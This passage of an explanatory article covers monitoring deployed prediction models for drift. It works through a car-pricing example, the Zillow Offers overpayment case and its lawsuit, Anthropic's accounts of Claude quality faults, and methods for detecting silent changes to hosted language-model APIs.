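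A more direct approach is to estimate how well the model is performing now, and some methods do this from the model's own confidence. If an X-ray classifier gives 90% confidence for each answer, and that confidence is justified, about nine answers in ten should be right. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes two versions. Difference of Confidence treats a fall in average confidence as an estimate of the fall in accuracy. ATC sets a confidence threshold and counts every prediction below it as wrong.

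Both assume that the model's confidence means the same as it did on the old data. This assumption is plausible when the model meets more of the cases that were already hard for it. It fails when the same inputs lead to a new outcome, as with the charge on older diesels, because the model's confidence would not change.

A second group of methods reuses old outcomes. Suppose the car firm knows from past sales that the model underpays by $400 on petrol cars and overpays by $600 on electric ones. When the mix changes to 40% petrol and 60% electric, the firm can calculate the new average error in the same week:

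0.4 × (−$400) + 0.6 × $600 = +$200

Statisticians call this importance weighting. It assumes that the outcomes for each kind of car are the same as before and only the mix of cars has changed. Another method, based on optimal transport, assumes that the cases are the same and only their recorded inputs have changed. It matches each new case to an old one and uses the old case's outcome for the new one.

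Leest and colleagues tried both on the streaming data, separately and together. They added more customers who seldom listened, and they set the recorded listening of half the customers to zero, as a failed data link would. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of performance from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed leavers and false alarms.

| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
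|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded listening | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true but did worse than assuming no change when the assumption was false. When both changes occurred together, using neither method was better. A team that doesn't know what caused a change therefore can't tell from the data alone whether to trust the estimate.

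Their own method first reproduces the known data faults on old cases and then adjusts the mix. When they removed some of the streaming data, the average error in the F1 estimate was 0.07, compared with 0.11 when assuming no change. But they had specified which faults were present. In the twelve-week simulation, the method also failed to detect a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled for reasons they could not establish.

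### Recent tests for harmful changes

Other recent methods try to raise an alarm only when a change does harm. Nguyen and colleagues create many slightly different versions of the deployed model, all consistent with its training data, and measure how often the deployed model's answers differ from those of the version that disagrees with it most. If they differ much more often than they did on healthy data, the training data probably did not determine the right answers for the current cases.

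The method was tested on data where performance was known to fall, with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. On microscope images from a new hospital, it detected the problem in 89% of trials with ten images and 99% with 50. On heart-disease records from different hospitals, it detected the problem in 38% of trials with ten patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50. The heart-disease rates varied so much between runs that the drop at 20 patients may be due to chance. The method raised few alarms on the hospital data that had changed harmlessly, as designed.

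Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. The second model only has to separate cases with large errors from the rest reasonably well, even if its estimates are inaccurate. The method raises an alarm when the share of cases flagged by the second model rises too far. Its limit on false alarms holds if wrongly flagged cases do not become more common after deployment, and they found only slight violations of this assumption in their tests.

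The researchers, from the bank J.P. Morgan, created thousands of artificial shifts in data on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health by leaving some kinds of case out of the training data and then gradually bringing them back. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. They then tested it on real differences between US states and between years, using models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. It detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. The second result is probably the better guide to practice, because nobody designed those shifts to suit the method.

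Neither method would help with the car firm's 1% lean if it came from the market or from a fault in the code that turns prices into offers. Both methods depend on the inputs, which would look the same as before in either case. They are also meant to detect more or larger errors, while a small lean mainly changes the direction of errors. If the firm suspects the code, a simpler check is to reprice a stored set of cars every day and see whether the offers have changed.

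*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) instead criticizes such methods, including these two, because none connects its alarm to a procedure for deciding what to do next.

### Early signals for the car firm

The firm could also pay for better information or use what its sellers and staff already do as a signal. The table compares several signals, using the same CUSUM for each. The figures are based on invented but plausible assumptions, explained below.

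| Signal | 1% lean, in standard errors | Weeks to an alarm | Overpaid by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale of all 50 cars | 0.88 | 21, including the delay | $210,000 |
| Average of 100 offers | 0.33 | 85 | $850,000 |
| Acceptance rate on 100 offers | 0.50 | 38 | $380,000 |
| Immediate sale of 10 cars | 0.40 | 60 | $600,000 |
| Independent appraisal of all 50 cars | 1.13 | 9 | $90,000 |
| Appraisals corrected by 10 immediate sales | 0.55 | 31 | $310,000 |

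Most of the early signals arrive before the resale, but they are so much noisier that detecting a small systematic error with them takes longer than waiting for the resale.

**Immediate sales.** The firm could send ten cars a week straight to auction. It should choose them at random, because the results would not represent the rest if staff picked the cars that were easiest to sell. If an immediate sale usually brings a lower price, the firm must also allow for the normal discount and assume it stays the same. With ten cars, the standard error is 2.5%. The firm would have to sell about 30 of the 50 immediately to detect a 1% lean sooner than by waiting.

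A small random sample of immediate sales is a reasonable protection against large faults, though it is of little use for small ones. An error of 5% costs the firm $50,000 a week. Ten immediate sales a week would reveal it in about four weeks, whereas the ordinary resale results would take about ten. Finding it about six weeks sooner would save about $300,000.

**Appraisals.** A human appraiser or a second model can value every car on the day of purchase. If an appraiser notices smoke and dents but can't predict luck at the auction, the offers might scatter by 6.2% around the appraisals, compared with 8% around the resale values. A 1% systematic error in the offers would then be detectable in about nine weeks. At $50 per car, the appraisals would cost $130,000 a year and save about $120,000 on each such fault, so they are worth considering if the firm expects about one fault a year.

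The appraisals can reveal the model's error only if they don't share it. If the second model learned from the same asking prices as the first, both could be too high and still agree. A human appraiser who sees the offer first may settle on a figure close to it. And if the appraiser becomes more cautious over the months, the chart will show a bias that the model doesn't have.

The firm can remove a bias in the appraisals by comparing some of them with true results:

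estimated lean = average of (offer − appraisal) on all cars + average of (appraisal − true price) on the cars sold immediately

For example, if offers average $500 above the appraisals, but the appraisals average $300 below the true price, the offers lean $200 too high. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Its estimate is right on average no matter how bad the appraisals are, as long as the checked cars are a random sample. But the ten checks add noise, so the wait is about 31 weeks, compared with 60 using the ten sales alone and nine if the firm trusts the appraisals.

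*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a model that classified increasingly noisy images. Each step included one case with a true answer and 15 that only a second model had labelled. The average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The paper's method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true answers raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no true answers raised no alarm during the test.

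In a second test, on a language model answering questions, the corresponding alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. A more accurate second model shortened the wait further. The gains were modest, and the test allowed a fairly high total false-alarm risk of 25%. The method also needs some true answers promptly, which a lender that waits 12 months for outcomes can't easily get.

**Acceptance rates** should rise if the offers are too high. Suppose an extra $200 raises the rate from 50% to 52.5%. With 100 offers a week, chance moves the weekly rate by about five percentage points, so the increase takes about 38 weeks to detect. A firm with four times as many offers would need about ten weeks, slightly less than the 12 or 13 weeks it would need using resale results.

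The acceptance rate can also rise because a competitor has cut its offers or because many owners need cash, so a firm that uses it as a signal is assuming that sellers' alternatives haven't changed. The firm can check some of these causes. If acceptances rise while competitors' offers stay the same, it has a reason to appraise a few more cars.

**Overrides.** The firm could count how often its staff buyers overrule absurd offers. Suppose they lower every offer that is at least 20% too high. They would do this about 32 times a year if the model had no systematic error, and about 46 times if its offers were 1% too high on average, which is too small a difference to notice quickly. A change in the buyers' habits could easily cause the same increase. The firm should record both the model's offer and the final one, because otherwise the corrections will hide some of the model's worst errors.

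Sellers' complaints can reveal offers that are too low, but sellers are unlikely to complain about being paid $200 too much. A lender has the same problem when it approves loans it should have refused.

Naveed and colleagues list validating proxy signals as one of six areas that need work. In principle, the car firm can do this from its own records by comparing the signal it had in each past week with the errors it learned of later. But a firm that has seen few faults will have little evidence of how the signal behaves during one.

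### When decisions affect the outcomes that return

Even complete resale results cover only the cars the firm bought. Suppose it makes offers on 100 cars, each of which should cost $20,000. It offers $1,600 too much for half of them and $1,600 too little for the other half, so the average error is zero. 70% of the sellers with high offers accept, and 30% of those with low offers do.

| Offer | Offers made | Offers accepted | Total error on accepted offers |
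|---|---|---|---|
| $1,600 too high | 50 | 35 | +$56,000 |
| $1,600 too low | 50 | 15 | −$24,000 |
| All | 100 | 50 | +$32,000 |

The firm overpays by an average of $640 a car, or 3.2%, even with a model that has no systematic error across all its offers. This happens because sellers know something about their own cars and are more likely to accept when the firm offers too much. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. In the running example, the healthy model has an average error of zero on the cars the firm buys, so the firm must already be offering somewhat less than it thinks the cars are worth.

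This allowance can become too small without any change in the model. Suppose sellers begin to compare offers online and accept 80% of the high offers but 20% of the low ones. The firm still buys 50 cars, 40 at the high price and ten at the low one, but its average overpayment rises from $640 to $960, an increase of 1.6% of the price. The cars offered to the firm, its offers and the share of offers accepted have not changed, so tests on them would miss the increase. The firm could detect it from resale results or an appraisal of the purchased cars.

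To tell whether the model or the sellers have changed, the firm also needs information about the cars it did not buy. It could appraise a random sample of them, or look up what they later sold for. The model needs correcting if the error has grown over all offers, but if it has grown only on accepted offers, the firm needs a larger allowance.

Lenders have a harder version of this problem, because they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose a bank rejects 300 applicants a month, with an average predicted default rate of 20%. If only 10% would have defaulted, the bank is turning away 270 people a month who would have repaid, rather than the 240 it expects. Its results on approved loans can show no sign of this error, and if it retrains the model only on those loans, the error may continue indefinitely.

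The bank could approve 30 of the 300 at random each month. Over a year it would make 360 such loans and expect 72 defaults, give or take about eight. If only 36 defaulted, the model would clearly be too strict. But the bank would have to accept some avoidable losses, and it would not know how the last of these loans turned out until two years after the experiment began.

In medicine, the response to a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients may develop sepsis, and 40 of them would do so without early treatment. If treatment prevents half of those cases, only 20 patients develop sepsis, and the 20 prevented cases look like false alarms. A hospital that starts treating patients faster could therefore see its model's apparent accuracy fall. It needs to record who was treated, and when, before it can judge whether the model has become worse.

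## What happened when Zillow paid too much for houses?

Zillow had the same problem as the car firm, on a far larger scale. From 2018 its Zillow Offers unit bought houses at prices based largely on computer models, repaired them and resold them. In November 2021 the company closed the unit, with actual and expected losses of more than half a billion dollars. So much is known about the case because investors sued, but much of the detail comes from their side or from anonymous employees.

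### How Zillow priced, bought and resold homes

Zillow's website shows a "Zestimate", an automatic estimate of market value, for over 100 million US homes. An owner who liked the figure could ask the company for an offer. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) summarises the investors' complaint, which describes how the company set its offers. Before Zillow made an offer, a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate, and other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021, Zillow began making initial offers in some markets directly from the Zestimate, without the expert's adjustment.

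Zillow had to wait longer for true outcomes than the car firm's eight weeks. *Brief in Opposition* (Jaeger, 2026), a filing by the lead investor, quotes Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, as saying that the company had to forecast prices three to six months ahead.

On a call with investors, Zillow Group (2021) described a target of keeping the average result per home within 200 basis points (2%) of break-even in either direction. The company also had a growth target of 5,000 homes a month, which Barton had announced in 2019.

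### From underpaying to overpaying

In early 2021 house prices were rising fast. According to former employees in the complaint, Zillow's models underestimated the rise, so its offers were too low and it missed its purchase targets. The homes it did buy were very profitable, with an average result of plus 576 basis points in the second quarter, nearly three times the upper limit. The chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, told a conference that "a good chunk" of this came from rising prices. The unexpected profit was a sign of a systematic error towards paying too little, though few managers would treat such a profit as a fault.

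Zillow updated the Zestimate in June to make it react faster to the market. It also started a drive, which staff called Project Ketchup, to catch up with its rival Opendoor.

The investors allege that the project added "overlays" to the prices from the models and pricing analysts. According to the complaint, the increase averaged 4% to 8% between late May or early June and August, or $16,000 to $32,000 on a $400,000 home. In a later brief, Jaeger says the project started in March and the highest overlays were 7%, so the investors' own documents differ on the details.

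According to the complaint, Zillow bought an average of 1,823 homes a quarter in the two quarters before the overlays and 7,359 a quarter in the three quarters after. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold about 3,030 (sources differ slightly on the sales). It added about 6,650 homes to its stock that quarter without yet knowing what any of them would sell for.

According to the complaint, Zillow also tried to recover some of the cost by spending less on renovation, and contractors began to refuse its jobs. Two contractors told Business Insider that rivals paid more for the same work. Unrepaired homes piled up, and one employee put the cost of holding a home at $225 a day. At that rate, a 30-day delay would cost $6,750, or about 1.7% of the average sale price, which is most of the 2% that Zillow had allowed for error.

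On 18 October Zillow stopped signing new purchases. Salandro's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* quotes Wacksman's explanation at the time, an "operational backlog for renovations and closings". The investors allege that Zillow was already planning to close the business. Zillow announced the closure on 2 November.

In its results that day, Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet taken over, and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. It forecast an average loss of 5% to 7% for the fourth quarter.

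The write-down averages about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes, or 8% of the average sale price of roughly $387,000. This is only a rough guide to the pricing error, because such write-downs usually also allow for selling costs.

### What was visible, and to whom

Several groups had some evidence of trouble before November.

| When in 2021 | What was visible | To whom | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
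| About February | The goals of Project Ketchup | Staff on a company-wide call | A former employee, in the complaint |
| May or June | A plan to raise offers above the models' prices | Managers at a monthly planning meeting | A former employee, in the complaint |
| Months before the closure | Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, against a target of 50% to 60% | Staff in southern California | An anonymous employee, in Business Insider |
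| July or August | A backlog of homes | Staff and the chief executive | A former employee, in the complaint |
| August | Purchases had doubled in a quarter | Investors | Zillow |
| By September | A second-quarter result of plus 576 basis points | Investors | Zillow |
| Late October | Two-thirds of Zillow's homes were on sale for less than it had paid | Anyone who compared the prices | Financial press, according to Jaeger |

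The share of owners who accepted Zillow's offers was probably the earliest useful signal, because Zillow could measure it before reselling the houses. Suppose Zillow made 100 offers a week in a region and 60% of owners normally accepted, which was the top of the target range. A rise to 74% would be almost three standard errors, and the CUSUM described earlier would raise an alarm in about three weeks. Staff evidently noticed without a chart, but the employee said that "no one pumped the brakes."

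The resale results would also have shown the error clearly, but later. Zillow claimed in 2022 that half of its Zestimates for homes not on the market were within 6.9% of the sale price. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 10%. With some 230 sales in a week, and the 1% shared market noise assumed earlier for the car firm, an overpayment of 5% is about four standard errors. Zillow's error was much larger than the 1% lean that makes monitoring difficult, so the case is poor evidence on whether charts can find small errors, but better evidence on delay. A home bought in June at too high a price might not sell until September or later, and by the end of September Zillow had bought thousands more.

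Asking prices are available sooner than sale prices, and outsiders could use them too. Kahn (2021), in *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, describes a Bank of America report that examined more than 300 homes Zillow had bought and put up for sale, and found that the company had vastly overpaid in some cities. An asking price is a weak proxy for value because the seller chooses it, but a company that asks less than it paid for a home has evidently lowered its estimate of the home's value.

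The pricing analysts were well placed to notice that a particular offer was too high, because they had valued the home themselves, but they probably couldn't do much about it. According to the investors, managers added the overlay on top of the analysts' figure, so even a perfect valuation would have led to an offer several per cent too high. The court's summary of the complaint mentions no way for an analyst to refuse an overlay. In the markets with direct Zestimate offers, the initial offer did not involve an analyst.

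Senior managers could change the policy. Former employees say in the complaint that executives discussed the overlays at monthly meetings. One recalls that when someone asked Barton about the backlog at a meeting in July or August, he said the company might slow or stop its purchases, which continued until October.

An accountant told Business Insider that management showed little concern as more homes sold at a loss. Part of the plan was to lose some money at first to gain market share. This makes monitoring harder, because a loss no longer means something has gone wrong. Managers who accept a planned loss of, say, 2% per home need to write that figure down in advance, or they can explain away a 6% loss as part of the plan.

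### How the lawsuit ended

Investors first sued in November 2021, claiming that Zillow had misled them in August by attributing the jump in purchases to better pricing models without mentioning the overlays. Zillow denied fraud. KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* quotes a court filing in which Zillow's lawyers said the company had disclosed the risks of a new business that "simply did not work out".

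In December 2022 the district court let most of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge has to assume that the complaint is true, so the ruling did not establish any of the facts above. The court later allowed the investors to sue as a class. The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld that decision, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026 (docket of *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger*, 2026).

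*Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, Law360's list of the steps in the case, gives September 2027 as the trial date. The trial will probably never take place, because Zillow told the judge on 28 October 2026 that it had agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle, according to *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit* (Corso, 2026). The judge still has to approve the class settlement. The suit was about what Zillow told its investors, so even a verdict might not have explained why it overpaid for houses.

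### The market, the sellers or the management?

Barton blamed the market, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". There is some support for this. Zillow's results missed the target in both directions within a year, after a pandemic that first froze the housing market and then sent prices up at an unprecedented rate. Jaeger points out in a brief that competitors stayed open when Zillow stopped buying. This is weak evidence against Barton's explanation, since a competitor can stay open and still lose money.

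If the market was the main cause, better monitoring would have helped only a little, because finding an error in the last forecast doesn't make the next one right. A limit on the number of unsold homes would have protected Zillow better, as would a rule that it could buy more homes only as resale results came in.

A second possible cause is adverse selection. Like the car firm's sellers, owners were more likely to accept an offer that was too high. This must have affected Zillow to some extent, but it does not easily explain why the results got so much worse in 2021. Other things being equal, selection matters less when a buyer gets 74% of the homes than when it gets half, because its purchases are closer to a complete sample of the homes on offer.

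Zillow could have tested for selection more easily than most companies because when owners rejected its offer and sold to someone else, the sale price generally became public. If its estimates were right on average for those homes but too high for the ones it bought, the cause was selection, and Zillow needed a larger safety margin in its offers. If the estimates were too high for both groups, it needed to correct the model.

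The investors argue that Zillow overpaid because managers chose to bid more than the models and analysts advised. The timing fits, since purchases quadrupled after the overlays began, and the employees who spoke to Business Insider also described higher offers in pursuit of market share. Zillow disputes this. Zillow Group's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) describes the overlays as manual adjustments that helped the models react to volatile prices. It adds that the models did improve, but that later data showed the improvement was too small to make the business viable.

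Rough arithmetic shows how the market and the overlays may both be to blame. Suppose that in the spring homes sold for 6% more than the models had allowed for, which is close to the 576 basis points that Zillow earned. Managers respond by adding 6% to every offer, the middle of the alleged range. Zillow then breaks even if prices keep beating the forecast by 6%, but loses 6% if the forecast is right. Going from a 6% gain to a 6% loss is a swing of 1,200 basis points, about the size of the swing in Zillow's letter to shareholders, as quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

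The match shows that an overlay could have been a sensible correction when managers chose it and a costly mistake by the time the homes sold. It does not prove that this happened, and the calculation leaves out the renovation backlog. Western Electric had a similar problem when it adjusted its machines after every deviation. Zillow's position was worse because it had to wait months to see the effect of each adjustment and kept buying homes while it waited.

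The overlay explanation has the clearest consequence for monitoring. A team that compares only the model's prices with resale values could find nothing wrong while the company overpays for every home. The team should split the error in two:

overpayment = (offer − model's price) + (model's price − right price)

Suppose the model values a home at $400,000, Zillow pays $424,000, and the resale shows that it should have paid $392,000. Zillow has overpaid by $32,000. On the day of the offer, it knows that it is paying $24,000 more than the model's value, but it learns about the model's $8,000 error only at resale. Adding up the amounts paid above the model's values each week would show managers how much they were betting that the model was too low. The total would not give anyone the authority to stop the purchases.

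Zillow argued in court that there was no real distinction between changing the model and adding an overlay. That is true for the seller, since both change the offer, but the reason for the change matters for monitoring. If managers add 6% because recent sales beat the model by 6%, they should reduce it when sales stop doing so. If they add 6% to buy more homes, they can't tell from the sales data when to stop until they see losses. If they write down the reason when the overlay begins, someone could at least check later whether it still applies.

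### Did Zillow's estimates distort the prices they learned from?

The Zestimate might also influence the market it measures. If a high estimate leads to a high sale price, and the model then learns from that price, an error could sustain itself. The error would be hard to detect because actual sale prices would appear to confirm the estimate.

In *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) studied whether Zestimates affect home prices, using data from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. They looked at three occasions in 2019 when Zillow updated its algorithm and many Zestimates suddenly changed. The homes had not changed, so any response in prices probably came from the new estimates. Simply comparing estimates with prices would not have been enough, because a nice house may have both a high estimate and a high price.

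When the Zestimate before listing was 1% higher, sellers asked 0.733% more on average. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by only 0.081%. Listings and sales also affected Zestimates, because Zillow quickly updated its estimates for the home and for similar homes nearby.

So a loop exists, but the errors in it faded. In a simulation, each step passed on only part of an error, and averaging over several comparable homes reduced it further. Fu and colleagues then looked at the months after the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, comparing postcodes where prices had temporarily risen above the underlying trend with postcodes where they had temporarily fallen below it. The gaps between the two groups disappeared within a few months.

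This makes it unlikely that the Zestimate alone could have kept house prices too high for long. But the error could persist if a company kept adding to it. If half of each error passes into the next round of estimates, a single error of 4% falls to 2%, then 1%, and soon vanishes. If the company adds a new 4% every round, the total approaches 8%. These numbers are invented, and Zillow bought too small a share of homes to have such an effect on most markets. However, the study's data come from before Zillow's buying spree, so they can't rule out a local effect.

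The loop also limits how Zillow could check its own purchases. The Zestimate uses a home's asking price once the home is listed, and the estimate's typical error falls from 6.9% to 1.9%. If Zillow listed an overpriced house at what it had paid, the new Zestimate would move towards that figure, and anyone checking Zillow's price against it would partly be comparing the price with itself. A fair check would have to use the estimate from before the listing.

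## What happens when the drift comes from the supplier of the model?

Zillow built its own pricing models and decided when to change them. Many firms now rent a model from a supplier, which can change it at any time. Suppose the car firm uses a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, to read each seller's description of a car and estimate the cost of repairs. Software then deducts the estimate from the offer. If an update by the supplier lowers the estimates by an average of $200, offers rise by an average of $200, or 1%, even though the firm has changed nothing.

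The firm's software sends text to the model and receives answers through a connection called an API. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that suppliers update the model, its safety rules and the servers behind it without changing the address that customers use. The model may then become less accurate, refuse requests it used to accept, or return answers in a format that the customer's software can't read. An unreadable format usually produces an error message, but a repair estimate that is $200 too low produces none.

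Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of such problems. Because the company was reporting on itself, the accounts are better evidence of the engineering causes than of how much customers lost.

### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three accidental faults in the systems that run Claude. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long texts and got worse answers. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on its own platform by 16 September.

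The rates behind these averages differed widely between customers. Once a request reached a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same one. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18%.

The second fault began on 25 August. A wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a piece of code might contain an obvious mistake. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

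The third fault began on 25 or 26 August (the report gives both dates). A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and choosing among the likely ones. New code for this step exposed an old fault in the underlying software, which sometimes removed the most probable word from the choices. Engineers had removed a workaround from December 2024 that was hiding the old fault, because they believed they had solved the problem. Anthropic confirmed the effect on one model, Haiku 3.5, and reversed the change there on 4 September. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user complaints that fitted the fault.

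Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. On 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began, it told customers that it had found and resolved two faults, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), spot checks by engineers, and a trial release to a small group. It says that its tests were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The first fault must also have been hard to see because it affected a small share of requests. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and Claude normally gets 90% right but only 50% on a wrong server. If 0.8% of the questions go to a wrong server, the score falls by 0.3 percentage points, about a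 third of its standard error. At 16%, it falls by 6.4 points, which is hard to miss, provided the test questions take the same route as customers' requests.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis because Anthropic limits when its engineers can read customers' conversations, especially ones nobody has reported, so they often could not examine the bad answers. A customer can freely read its own requests. If the car firm stores each request and answer with the time, model version and settings, it can look for a fault itself and send the supplier an example to reproduce.

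### Three product changes in 2026

The trouble in spring 2026 came from the software around the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says it affected Claude Code, a related product called Claude Cowork, and a kit that developers use to build their own tools. The API was not affected, so a firm that sent its requests directly to the model should have noticed no change.

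On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Long waits had made the program look frozen, and in Anthropic's tests the lower setting was much faster and only slightly worse. Anthropic announced the change inside the program. Users complained that the program seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

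On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to speed up sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. The software should have deleted the model's earlier reasoning once, but it did so again at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The fault had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Most tests would not trigger it because they don't leave a session idle for an hour and then resume it. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the fault on 10 April.

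On 16 April, along with a new model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The company gave no comparable figure for the other two changes.

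One customer, the security firm TrustedSec, reported a much larger decline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, quotes the firm's head as saying his team measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Nolan does not describe the team's method or the period it covered, so the figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 3%. But it suggests that a supplier's test score may be a poor guide to what a particular customer loses.

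According to Nolan, Anthropic's early statements implied that users were largely to blame, and the company later pointed to changes it had already announced. It published its full explanation on 23 April. The programmer Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints reflected real problems, but not in the models themselves. Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company denies ever intentionally degrading its models, but it knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in return for speed when it lowered the default effort.

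At least one subscriber has sued over the decline. *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (Varona, 2026) reported the proposed class action in a California federal court on 27 July. The plaintiff is Isabelo Pascual, and the suit covers people who subscribed directly between 4 March and 6 May, according to the trade newsletter Shopifreaks (*Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers*, 2026). He objects that Anthropic reset usage limits but gave no refunds. These are allegations, and it is unclear how far the case has advanced since the summer. On 6 November a judge allowed parts of another suit against Anthropic to proceed, but that suit concerns advertised usage limits, not quality (NDTV, *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*).

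### Why the faults looked like noise

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Users | Users |
| Where the faults were | Servers and the software on them | Product software, settings and instructions |
| Longest fault | 30 days to the fix, 42 until it reached all of Anthropic's own platform | 34 days |
| From the first fault to a full public explanation | 43 days | 50 days |
| Promised changes to monitoring | More sensitive tests, run continuously on live systems; better tools for studying users' reports | Broad tests for every change to the instructions; longer trials and gradual releases; more staff on the public version |

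All three faults of 2025 overlapped for a time, as did the first two of 2026, and each affected different users at different times. In late August 2025, one customer might have complained about strange characters while another got slightly worse answers and a third saw nothing wrong. When averaged over all users, the effects looked like a small, irregular decline with no single cause.

The car firm had a similar problem when errors on petrol and electric cars cancelled out in the overall average. Separate charts for each model, server type and product version would have given Anthropic a better chance of finding the faults. Some checks do not require judging quality. For example, counting the short requests on servers meant for long texts might have exposed the routing fault within days.

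Anthropic's promises in 2025 did not prevent a similar delay in 2026, when neither the company's tests nor its staff's use of the product at first reproduced the complaints. The company may still have kept those promises, since tests on live servers can miss a fault that occurs only when someone returns to an idle session. But a customer that relies entirely on its supplier's monitoring may wait a month or more to hear of a problem.

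### How often do hosted models change?

An early study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. The supplier had disclosed that these versions differed, so the study could not show whether suppliers change models without saying so.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. Some suppliers return the probabilities of the most likely next words along with the answer. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each of which is one model at one supplier, and watched for a lasting jump in these probabilities. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year, with none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They had no independent record of what had changed. Two suppliers they asked, Lambda and Nebius,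 declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace return probabilities. They therefore developed a method that detects changes to a model from its answers alone. They search for short prompts on which the model is almost undecided between two first words for its answer. Even a tiny change to the model can make a prompt that used to produce both words produce only one.

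Researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. According to its public change log, the supplier Together AI caused one of these by redirecting requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The researchers mostly monitored inexpensive services, so the rate of change may not apply to the models that large firms typically buy.

Both methods cost under a dollar per endpoint per year for hourly checks, but they don't show whether a change matters to the customer. A new model might answer "x" differently but estimate repairs exactly as before. The methods can also miss a fault that affects few requests. The second method sends 15 requests a day to each endpoint, and if 0.8% of requests go to a wrong server, there is only an 11% chance that any of the 15 will. The car firm could use either method to trigger a fuller test on its own cases.

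### Asking about the same cars twice

For the fuller test, the firm stores descriptions of 100 cars and the model's repair estimates, then sends the model the same descriptions every week. Here are the estimates for five of the cars before and after an update.

| Stored car | Original estimate | New estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | $250 | −$150 |
| B | $2,300 | $1,850 | −$450 |
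| C | $900 | $950 | +$50 |
| D | $3,100 | $2,900 | −$200 |
| E | $1,300 | $1,050 | −$250 |
| Average | $1,600 | $1,400 | −$200 |

Repair costs vary widely between cars. If their standard deviation is $1,000, the difference between the average for 100 cars last month and the average for 100 different cars this month has a standard error of $141 (√2 × $1,000 ÷ √100). A $200 fall in the average could easily be chance.

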